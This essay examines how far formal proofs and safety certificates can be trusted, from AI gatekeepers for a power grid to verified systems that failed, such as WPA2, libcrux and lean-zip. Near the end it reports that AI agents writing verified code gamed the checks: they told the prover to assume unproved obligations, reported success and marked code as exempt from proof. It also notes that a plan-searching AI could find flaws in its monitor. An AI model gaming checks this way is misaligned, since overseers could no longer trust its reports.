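After a clean year, the middle row is about the worst case, because a model that fails on 0.27% of days can go a year without failing but still fails often enough to matter. An assessor who doesn't know the failure rate can use that row as a ceiling. Statisticians call the general method conservative Bayesian inference. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the assessor commits only to beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Of all the starting beliefs compatible with this, the assessor then uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

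On the grid, ten clean years would lower the ceiling to about 2 × 10^-6, only twice the certified figure. A long record is therefore valuable, but this calculation assumes that each day is an independent and similar test. If a wrong model instead fails only in a once-in-a-decade storm, and always fails then, a clean year is 90% likely even with the wrong model. After that year, there is still a 0.9% chance that the model is wrong. On the morning of the storm, the chance of an overload is also 0.9%, or nine thousand times the certified figure. Anyone who cites a clean record as a reason to widen a gatekeeper's remit should first check whether the record includes such a storm.

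A record's reliability also depends on the quality of its log. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. They found that if the log records errors without their type, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

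Interventions are hard to evaluate because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, usually with another model. The grid's gatekeeper would have the same problem, since nobody can observe whether a blocked plan would have caused a blackout. And "365 days without an overload" could describe an uneventful year or one in which the backup prevented a dozen overloads, which would be evidence against the model.

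### Twenty gatekeepers and one model

Suppose twenty regions each have a gatekeeper with its own world model, and each model has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If all twenty gatekeepers use the same model, there is a 99% chance that none is wrong and a 1% chance that they all are.

The expected number of wrong gatekeepers is 0.2 whether they share a model or use independent ones, so a regulator who looked only at averages would see no difference. But the chance that all twenty are wrong is 10^-40 with independent models and one in a hundred with a shared model. This matters because a region that runs short of power can import it from its neighbours, unless they have run short at the same time.

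Sharing one model across twenty regions also has advantages. The model gets 7,300 days of operation a year, and one correction fixes it everywhere. But a cold front that crosses all twenty regions in a night is closer to one test than to twenty.

Separate teams might still make the same mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the failure rates of two redundant components multiply only if the failures are independent. Software engineers once hoped to exploit this by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 runs, all three would fail together once in a billion. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, recounts that experiments and theory both undermined the idea because failures were correlated. Some inputs are hard for every team, so when one program fails, the input was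 probably a hard one and the others are more likely to fail too. An unprecedented cold front would be a hard input for any team of demand modellers.

Arguments give more confidence together when they rely on different facts. Ord and colleagues commend a study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider in which each layer of argument covers part of the doubt left by the one before. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that reasoning failed too, the survival of old, dense stars would still limit how fast a black hole could grow.

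### Can software be perfect?

Bev Littlewood, a British specialist in software reliability, found another way to combine a proof with a probability. He proposed asking how likely a program is to be perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs. Rushby derives a simple bound from this. Perfect software never fails, and the worst that imperfect software can do is fail every time, so

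P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect).

This is the formula from *Probing the Improbable* with "perfect" in place of "sound" and the most pessimistic value for the flawed case. It suits formal verification well because a proof is evidence that a program has no faults of a certain kind. As Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that isn't direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

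The idea grew out of Littlewood's work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The station's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was faultless, so it was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor, and that system could plausibly have no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) proved in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that if the complex system in such a pair fails on a fraction p of demands and the simple one has a probability q of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most p × q. Both can fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. These probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple system is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every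 demand. Once p is known, learning that fact gives no further information about whether the complex system will fail on a given demand.

With p = 10^-3 and q = 10^-2, the product is 10^-5. They add another 10^-5 for causes that could make both systems fail at once, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirements, which brings the total to about 2 × 10^-5. Improving the two systems can't reduce the total below the 10^-5 allowed for these common causes.

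A gatekeeper resembles the simple system, and Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to aircraft monitors that watch a more complex component. But the multiplication assumes that the complex system's failures are independent of the monitor's faults. An AI that keeps searching until a plan passes may well break that assumption, because a long enough search tends to find any flaw in the gatekeeper. In the worst case, the bound goes back to q, or one in a hundred.

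Perfection does not extend to the world model either. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor, working exactly as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were struggling to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "perfection" is the wrong standard for the property a monitor checks, because that property is a model of external reality and fits some situations better than others.

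The same limit applies to the figures that Rushby suggests for verified software. He thinks it is feasible to reduce the chance of an error in writing down the formal statements to about one in 10,000, the chance of a gap in the analysis to a similar figure, and the chance of a faulty proof tool to one in 100,000 or less. He excludes mistakes in the underlying requirements because they would call the whole safety case into question. That exclusion is fair for a small backup program, but most of the doubtful assumptions in a gatekeeper for the power grid concern those requirements.

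The figures are also expert judgements. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. For learned models, experts may not even be able to make such a judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* that a self-driving car builds its model of the road through machine learning, and they hold that nobody can assure the accuracy of such a model. So it makes sense to talk about the probability that a 300-line proof checker is perfect, but not the probability that a learned world model is.

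### From the model to the world

Climate scientists have an established way of dealing with this. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses "model-land" for the imaginary place where researchers judge models against other models and every probability is well defined. The grid's one-in-a-million probability is a model-land number. It leaves out "Big Surprises", events that the model can't produce and to which it therefore assigns no probability.

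They describe two ways to decide how far to trust a model. In "weather-like" tasks, forecasters make the same kind of prediction hundreds of times and compare the results with what happened. In "climate-like" tasks, the outcome comes too late or too rarely for that, so experts have to use their judgment. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had models that gave a central 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. Scientists who had worked on the models themselves had raised the estimated chance of landing outside the range from 10% to roughly 33%.

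Tomorrow's electricity demand is weather-like, and we can learn a good deal about it from ten years of records. A claim of one overload in a million days is climate-like, since nobody will ever watch the grid for that long. The equivalent of the climate panel's correction would be a line under the certificate: "We put the chance that this model is inadequate this winter at 1%." Leaving that line out treats the chance as zero because, as Thompson and Smith point out, presenting a model's output at face value amounts to judging that its structure is perfect. People may still hesitate to print such a soft number next to a proof.

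Modellers could instead put the doubt inside the model by allowing a range of probabilities, just as the grid model allows a band of demand. This approach is called imprecise probability. Suppose the grid overloads only if two transmission lines fail on the same day, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the daily risk of an overload is one in a million. But a storm could bring down both lines. Modellers who don't know how the failures are related can allow every possibility, including that the lines always fail together, which makes the verifier's worst case one in 1,000.

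That is much more honest, and it would have caught the frozen power stations of December 2022 if the modellers had treated cold weather and equipment failure the same way. But the resulting bound is a thousand times weaker, so the gatekeeper would block the plan.

Modellers can also include rival models, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to cover a probability distribution over several world models. If the modellers gave 99% to the main model and 1% to a rival in which the grid fails on 1% of days, the verifier would calculate a daily failure probability of 1.01 × 10^-4, and the certificate would already include the correction.

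This works only for doubts that somebody has thought to write down. If both lines also depend on a control room that can flood, but the model leaves out the control room, there is no flood probability to widen. Thompson and Smith explain why this gap is hard to close. An uncertain quantity, such as a failure rate, is a number, and statisticians know how to spread probability over numbers. If the model's structure is wrong, the whole function is wrong, and it isn't clear how to spread probability over all the possible functions. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that one can allow for errors in the parts of an argument, but not fully for the possibility that the argument itself is flawed.

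Imprecise probabilities can therefore make P(flawed) smaller, but somebody still has to estimate the remaining probability from outside the model. That remainder might be small for a power grid, because engineers have a century of experience with what goes wrong, but it could be most of the risk in a new field.

### When a certificate is still the best evidence

A certificate can understate risk by a factor of a hundred and still be the best reason to approve a plan. Suppose the certificate puts the AI's daily risk of overloading the grid at one in a million, but the corrected figure is about one in 10,000. If human dispatchers working without the AI overload the grid on one day in 2,000, the AI's risk is still five times lower. An operator who rejected the certificate because its figure wasn't credible would accept an extra overload roughly every seven years.

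Testing often can't provide the missing evidence. To show with 95% confidence that overloads happen on no more than one day in a million, the operator would need about three million days without an overload, or 8,200 years. Aircraft regulations require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and Rushby cites a calculation that a suitable test campaign could take 114,000 years. For events this rare, people have to reason from models, which has an encouraging record in engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

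Carefully adding up doubts can also lead to too little trust. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety arguments, includes a way to sum the doubts about each claim. With 50 claims and a 2% doubt about each, the doubts total 100% and no confidence remains, even though the chance that all 50 hold would be 36% if they were independent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that confidence can quickly drop to zero in this way for larger arguments unless assessors adjust it by hand. If several arguments all score zero, the scores can't help anyone choose between them.

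*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), on how society should treat catastrophic risks, argues that we have to use rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. On the grid, doing nothing while waiting for better numbers means either leaving the dispatchers in charge or paying every day for the backup's extra generators.

The decision may not need precise numbers, either. If a wrong model leads to failures on 1% of days, the AI is safer than the dispatchers as long as the chance of model error is below about 5%. Engineers who can't agree whether that chance is 1% or 3% can still agree to use the AI. If some think it could be 10%, another proof from the same model won't settle the matter, and they would do better to check the model against old storms.

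## Where have formally verified systems failed?

Nobody keeps a register of proofs that misled people, as Littlewood and Strigini complained. But since 2009 testers and attackers have examined several systems with published proofs, and their reports are the closest thing to a record of failures. Nearly all of these systems are ordinary software, and people wrote most of the proofs.

### Systems that held up

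The seL4 microkernel, the verified operating-system core that Ammann cites, probably has the best record. It controls which memory and devices each program may use. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires. Testing had found 16 defects in that code, and the proof work found another 144. Most were slips rather than flawed algorithms, but a slip in a kernel can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The proof assumes that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware work correctly.

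DARPA, the American defence research agency, then had professional hackers attack seL4. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *The HACMS Program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the attackers had six weeks and access to the source code. On the helicopter, they started with control of one compartment of the onboard computer, but failed to get out of it or disrupt the flight.

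Much of the helicopter's software had no proof. The kernel's proof covered the isolation between compartments, which was not breached. The engineers had also changed the design and rewritten a lot of code in safer languages, so the system's security can't be credited to the proof alone.

Even the verified kernel seL4 was exposed to a fault outside its proof. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let programs read memory they were not permitted to access. The seL4 developers had to change the Intel version of the kernel in response.

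### A compiler and three distributed systems

The CompCert compiler translates programs written in the language C into instructions for a processor. It has a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that each had only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the translations. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they could detect errors without working out the correct result by hand.

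Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to eleven development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. CompCert had errors too, in places its proof didn't reach. Some were in the front end, which reads the C code and which nobody had verified at the time. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for a 16-bit number, so it can't hold anything below −32,768. The description left out this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. (The next tool in the chain rejected it, so no faulty program resulted.)

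The researchers then tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations, though they found some in every other compiler in the study. Because they used the same kind of test on all the compilers, this result is some of the strongest evidence that proofs prevent bugs.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs that proofs had not ruled out in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 by reading and testing the code. Eleven were in the shim, a thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified core to the disk and the network. In Verdi, for example, a crash while the system was saving a snapshot of its state could lose data. Three bugs were in the specifications, and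 two were in the tools that ran the proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, whereas bug reports for comparable unverified systems did include protocol errors. Bugs outside the proofs can still crash a server, but engineers have a better idea of where to look for them. The assumptions that failed concerned a small fraction of the trusted base, and a tool the researchers built to test just those parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

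### What the Wi-Fi proof left out

The WPA2 protocol has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. When a phone joins a network, it and the router use a "handshake" to agree on a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan, Datta and colleagues, 2005) proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure who the other is. Despite this proof, Vanhoef and Piessens broke WPA2 in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017).

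Both proved properties still held, since the attack didn't reveal the key or let anyone impersonate the router in the handshake. But after agreeing on a key, a device installs it, meaning it starts encrypting with it. The encryption also uses a counter, which must never repeat under the same key. Vanhoef and Piessens found that an attacker could make many devices reinstall a key they were already using, which reset the counter and let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic.

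The handshake proof did not model key installation, so it could not require that the key be installed only once. Cryptographers had separately proved the encryption secure, provided the counter never repeats. Both proofs were correct, but neither showed that the handshake would keep the counter from repeating. A gatekeeper assembled from separately verified components could fail in the same way. For WPA2, the remedy included a better proof. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) models key installation and shows that the corrected protocol resists such attacks.

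### Thirteen flaws in two cryptographic libraries

In the most detailed recent case, the investigator and the developer disagree about what counts as a failure. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries of cryptographic code from a company called Cryspen. Nine were in code without proofs, and four were in the specifications and proofs themselves. (Some of Kobeissi's texts call the developer CE Labs. As Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains, that is a spin-off the company launched in June 2026 for its cryptographic engineering. Cryspen has since renamed itself pereq.)

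Kobeissi uses "verification theatre" to mean the gap between what a developer claims to have verified and what it has verified. Cryspen made strong claims about its libcrux library. Its documentation page, *libcrux 0.0.4*, has the tagline "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", though the same page calls the software pre-release and lists no supported versions. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, also quotes Cryspen as offering "the highest level of assurance". When the messaging app Signal adopted libcrux for part of its defence against future quantum computers, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who was Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (2025) that the code was formally verified for "functional correctness", among other properties.

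The attribution of the phrase "free of bugs" to Cryspen needs care. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) presents it as a quotation from Cryspen, but earlier in the post uses it without quotation marks, as Symbolic Software's own reading of the marketing.

The first of the nine flaws in unproved code became known in November 2025, when Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, found that libcrux turned the same starting number into different keys on two kinds of Arm computer. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), some processors lacked an instruction that the library used, and an unverified substitute gave wrong results. These corrupted the calculations that relied on them, so the library could produce invalid signatures and two parties could fail to agree on a key. Another flaw, inconsistent byte order, made real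 decryptions fail in Signal.

Others were missing or useless checks. A program has to reject any digital signature in which certain numbers are too large. In one setting the correct limit was 130,994, but a programmer had doubled one of the constants, which raised the limit to 262,066. The format can't represent anything above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything.

In the hpke-rs library, a counter that must never repeat reset to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The library also left out a required check on incoming keys, but RustSec notes that applications using hpke-rs with libcrux were not affected.

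In one case, a verified decryption routine correctly returned an error when it received a corrupted message, but the unverified code that called the routine didn't handle the error and crashed the program. The file contained code to handle the error correctly, but a programmer had disabled it.

### Errors inside the proofs

The four remaining flaws matter more for a gatekeeper because they concern the part that is supposed to need no further checking. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes three of them, all concerning ML-KEM, a standard method for two parties to agree on a secret key.

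ML-KEM compresses numbers and later expands them again. To expand a compressed number x of d bits, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A programmer can do the rounding by adding half the divisor and then discarding the remainder:

correct: ⌊(3329 · x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

in the specification: ⌊(3329 · x + 1664) / 2^d⌋

The constant 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, and someone evidently copied it from there. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

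The formula is wrong, but Symbolic Software overstates the error when it adds that the two formulas disagree on every input for the five values of d it lists. For d = 11, they agree on about two thirds of all inputs, including 0, which both turn into 0.

The second error was a missing conversion. ML-KEM puts some of its data into a different form to multiply faster, and has to convert it back before adding it to anything else. The specification for encryption skipped that step in one place, so it added values that were in different forms. The specification for decryption, thirty lines later, does the conversion correctly.

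The third was a false lemma (a smaller result that a larger proof relies on) about a routine that unpacks 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095. The lemma stated that each of these numbers fits into a single bit, so it must be 0 or 1. No sound proof checker would accept that, but Cryspen's checker never ran on it because the build system skipped slow proofs by default and treated them as accepted. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run with the slow proofs switched on. Cryspen's status page still listed the file as verified for correctness.

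Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports the fourth error, in the proofs for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. These proofs rely on definitions of what certain processor instructions do. One instruction multiplies two numbers, but its definition multiplied the first number by itself. The proof tool couldn't detect the mistake because the developers had hidden the definition from its automated solver and supplied unproved statements about multiplication instead.

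Symbolic Software's conclusion that the solver would accept incorrect code doesn't quite follow. According to its own post, the statements given to the solver describe ordinary multiplication, which is also what the processor does. Those statements contradict the definition, and a proof that used both could establish anything, but the solver is never given the definition. The error is embarrassing and makes the proofs hard to trust, though it is perhaps less disastrous than the post suggests.

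### Were there bugs in the verified code?

Cryspen gave its main answer a week after the first accusations. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that only some modules of libcrux have proofs, and that users must also trust the compiler, the system libraries and the proof tools. He took the blame for the faulty substitute instruction, which he had written. He said that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM errors it had found the same day.

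Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "verified code". All four errors were in specifications and proofs, and in each case the program running on people's devices behaved correctly. So Bhargavan's sentence is true of the running program. But users rely on a proof as evidence, and a proof that nobody checked, or that refers to the wrong formula, isn't evidence. The expansion routine was correct because its programmer had been careful, or because tests had caught any mistakes.

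However, Symbolic Software goes too far when it writes that even complete, fully checked proofs would only have shown the code to match the wrong definition. Code that computes the right answer doesn't match a wrong definition, so a working checker would have rejected the proof, and someone would have had to find out why. Writing a program and its specification separately is useful because a mistake in either one shows up as a disagreement between them. Cryspen lost that benefit by not running the check.

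Cryspen apparently believed it was running the proofs. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code must pass re-verification before Cryspen accepts it, and Cryspen told an audience of cryptographers much the same in its *RWC 2025 Slides* (2025). These statements are compatible with what Symbolic Software found if the automatic run left out the slow proofs and still passed each time.

Bhargavan's older project, HACL*, is better evidence for verification. Its verified code becomes 135,000 lines of C and assembly, with only 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. He reports that in nine years of use, the developers had to correct a specification twice, while users more often found bugs in the connecting code. If his account is complete, a little over 1% of the code produced most of the known bugs. The figures come from a developer of the library, but Firefox and Linux both use it, so many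 outsiders have had reason to examine the code.

Neither party is neutral. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released its own competitor to hpke-rs. In *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked it and then used the fixes without credit. Cryspen called Symbolic Software's disclosures irresponsible, though it credited the discoverer when it repaired the two faulty signature checks in March. Readers can check the formulas themselves, since the code and the standards are public.

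The same post reports five more bugs in related Cryspen projects. One of these projects, Bertie, sets up encrypted connections to websites and had been a subject of formal verification research. It never checked whether a website's certificate was genuine, so it could set up an encrypted connection to an impostor. Another project rejected about 75% of valid signatures of a common type. A simple test could have caught this without a proof, because the chance of ten valid signatures all passing was about one in a million.

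### Amazon's library

Kobeissi compares libcrux with the verified parts of AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, and finds the same types of failure in both. He thinks the difference is in how the developers handle them: how systematically they document what they have proved, whether the proofs run automatically, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs don't cover. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of his paper, adds that Amazon claims to have verified only parts of its code and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms.

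*Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* states that the Amazon proofs it describes cover only fixed input sizes, chosen to exercise every branch of the code. Kostic (2026), in *Deploying Formally Verified PQ Crypto at Scale*, explains that for the library's newer ML-KEM code, one tool shows that the C code uses memory safely and another shows that the assembly code computes the right results. Only some of the C code has also been proved to compute the right results.

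Clear documentation of what has been proved doesn't prevent bugs in the rest of the library. In March 2026, Amazon disclosed flaws in AWS-LC that could let someone bypass certificate checks (Underhill, 2026, *AWS-LC Flaws Could Bypass Certificate Verification*). But a customer who has read that the proofs cover particular cryptographic routines has no reason to think they also cover certificate checks, so Amazon's claim matches its evidence in a way that Cryspen's tagline did not.

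### A proof of the wrong thing

A zero-knowledge protocol lets one party convince another that it knows a secret, such as a password, without revealing it. The protocol must guarantee soundness, meaning that a dishonest party can't convince anyone of a false statement, and zero knowledge, meaning that the party being convinced learns nothing except that the statement is true.

A team wrote a version of a zero-knowledge protocol in EasyCrypt, a tool for machine-checked cryptographic proofs, and generated a program from it. Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025), in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, showed that the protocol's guarantees of soundness and zero knowledge both failed. A cheat could get an honest party to accept a false statement, and the party checking the statement could recover the secret. They blame the soundness failure on an incorrectly constructed proof and the leak on a deficient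 definition of zero knowledge, which the developers had inherited. They also found a gap in an older proof on which the EasyCrypt version was based.

Unlike the errors in libcrux's proofs, these affected the program itself. EasyCrypt had accepted the proofs, but they established something other than what the developers meant by "sound" and "zero knowledge". Pereira had been one of those developers, which may help explain how the team was able to examine the details so closely. Few outsiders would have the skill or patience to do the same.

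### Which link failed?

The table sorts these defects by the five links a certificate depends on. For software, "the world" is mainly the processor and whatever else the program interacts with.

| Link | Defects |
|---|---|
| World model | WPA2 model with no key installation; missing number limit in CompCert's PowerPC description; Meltdown; wrong multiplication in libcrux's processor description |
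| Specification | 3 of the 16 bugs in distributed systems; 2 wrong ML-KEM formulas in libcrux; 2 corrected specifications in HACL*; the zero-knowledge protocol |
| Deployed system | 11 of the 16 bugs in distributed systems; CompCert's front end; 9 flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs; HACL*'s connecting code |
| Proof checker | 2 of the 16 bugs in distributed systems; 1 false lemma in libcrux that nobody checked |
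| Assumptions during operation | None |

Some of these failures could be classified differently. The WPA2 specification, for instance, was also incomplete, because it had no rule against installing a key twice. The false lemma didn't expose a fault in the checker, because a build setting kept the checker from running.

Fonseca and colleagues and Kobeissi give full counts of defects, and 20 of the 29 were in code without proofs. That suggests an easy precaution, testing the unproved code hardest. This helps less with the power grid, where the doubtful part is the model of demand and equipment. Symbolic Software could show the ML-KEM formulas were wrong by comparing them line by line with a published standard. Nobody has published a standard for how a region behaves in a cold snap, so an auditor of the grid model would have nothing equally authoritative to compare it with.

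The row is probably empty because of how people look for bugs. Testers examine a system as it is at the time, and most don't come back years later to check whether its surroundings have changed. The hpke-rs counter comes closest to fitting that row, because it worked until the 4.3 billionth message.

### Chosen targets and missing comparisons

These studies can't be used to estimate how often verified systems fail. Investigators choose their targets, often because they already suspect a flaw, and publish when they find one. Kobeissi examined one company's products in depth, so the thirteen flaws he found are little evidence about the average verified library. The number of bugs found also depends on how long people search, and an enemy might have years rather than the six weeks the HACMS attackers had.

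To learn what proofs add, researchers would have to put equal effort into examining verified and unverified programs that do the same job. Yang and colleagues came close to that, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the proof from the effect of the team's care, since a team willing to spend years on a proof probably writes careful code anyway.

In *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2*, a newer comparison of ML-KEM implementations, a security researcher who writes as bshastry reported feeding identical inputs to five libraries. No two libraries disagreed in about 181 million comparisons of the functions they share. A later round compared libcrux with two others and found no disagreement about correct results in 77.7 million more. In these comparisons, well-tested libraries computed the same results whether or not they had proofs. A proof can still rule out rare errors, which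 agreement between libraries cannot.

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a project to prove that the basic building blocks of the programming language Rust handle memory safely. The project found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it did find missing safety labels, incorrect documentation, and some arithmetic operations that returned wrong results. The paper interprets the absence of new vulnerabilities as a sign that Rust's existing tests are good, and says the proofs are valuable because they cover inputs nobody tested. On seL4, by contrast, the proof effort found nine times as many defects as the testing before it. How much a proof adds seems to depend heavily on how well people had already tested the code.

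## What changes when AI writes the proofs?

People wrote most of the proofs in the cases so far, and the work was slow. A junior developer needed about six weeks to implement FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, and prove that the code would not crash in certain ways. Philipp (2026) reports in *The Prover Is the Judge* that AI agents did comparable work with about six hours of human supervision. That is a fortieth of the labour, or about a twentieth including time spent on reviewing and on preparing the agents' instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative, but even a much smaller saving would change which programs people bother to verify.

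When AI makes proofs easy to produce, more of the risk lies in the specifications and assumptions, as Ammann expects of ARIA's own approach. She wants people to audit those parts carefully. But her plan has teams of humans and AI systems write the specifications and world models together, so AI will help write what people are supposed to check. She lists as an open question how far the approach depends on the AI systems being reliable and well aligned.

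Issuing more certificates also produces more misleading ones, even if each is as reliable as before. Suppose one specification in 50 contains a serious mistake. A company that verifies ten programs a year will issue a misleading certificate about once every five years. If cheaper proofs let it verify 400 programs a year, it will issue about eight misleading certificates a year.

### A verified program meets a fuzzer

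In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and unpacks files, and proved it correct. They used Lean, a programming language in which people can also state theorems. A small core program called the kernel checks the proofs. The main theorem covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, introduced the lean-zip theorem with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input" (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). The theorem does hold for every input, but it shows only that lean-zip can recover data it compressed itself, and people often unpack files that strangers send them. A program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so the developers needed further proofs about the compression format.

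A programmer then tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of distorted inputs to look for failures. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog kirancodes.me, the programmer removed the theorems and documentation and gave the job to a Claude agent, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried about 105.8 million inputs. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, but found two bugs outside it.

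One bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To allocate n bytes of memory for a program, the runtime adds 24 for its own use. The largest number it can represent is 2^64 − 1, so if n is that large, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, and the program reads a file into a space that may be far too small for it. A 156-byte file with a false size in its header was enough to trigger the bug. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, so a gatekeeper written in Lean would have had it too.

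The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. This code used the size given in the header without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. An ordinary unzip program first checks the listed size against the file.

This result reflects well on the proofs and is much like what testers found in CompCert. But the slogan could mislead people, since someone who hears "every possible input" will probably think of every possible ZIP file.

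### Every proof obligation passed

Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had agents write a much larger collection of software, including encryption routines and a messaging program. The agents used SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. SPARK's proof tool divides verification into small statements called proof obligations, and all 49,280 of them passed. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp chose among the options they offered and reviewed the results, but wrote none of their code or proofs.

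FrodoKEM still contained an error. The routine that encodes a message packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The smallest version passed the official tests, which compare a program's output with published answers. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, though the specification was arguably closer to missing than wrong. The obligations for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and not whether the routine gave the right answer. The tool had proved that some simpler routines gave correct results, but had not done so for any of the schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Someone who saw only the total of 49,280 could easily miss the difference.

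Another agent-written program handled SSH, a standard for logging in to remote computers securely. The agent had swapped two of the inputs used to make the encryption keys. Every proof obligation passed and the opening handshake seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, which other people had written. Two copies of the agent's program could presumably have exchanged messages without error, because both would have made the same swap.

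The agents also cheated. When one could not prove some obligations about ML-KEM, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed and banned the practice. Agents then began to mark code as exempt from proof. He could not ban this outright because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be exempt. He concludes that an agent which optimises for a passing check may weaken what is checked instead of improving the code. An AI that submits plans to a gatekeeper would have the same incentive if it also helped write the specification.

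### Reading 5,000 lines instead of 130,000

A verifier often relies on another program, called a solver, to search for a case in which the code breaks its specification. If the solver reports that no such case exists, the verifier treats that as success. Anyone can check a case that the solver finds, but a report that none exists gives them nothing to check, and the solver may be wrong.

For *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), agents built programs that check a solver's reasoning step by step. They wrote 44,653 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust. A person reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs. The specifications came to about 2,500 lines, plus a similar number restating them for a second tool, which is about 4% as much text as the agents produced.

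The checkers helped Philipp find errors in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. One of those three read −010 as −8, because a leading zero marks a base-8 number in some programming languages, and so accepted a proof of something false.

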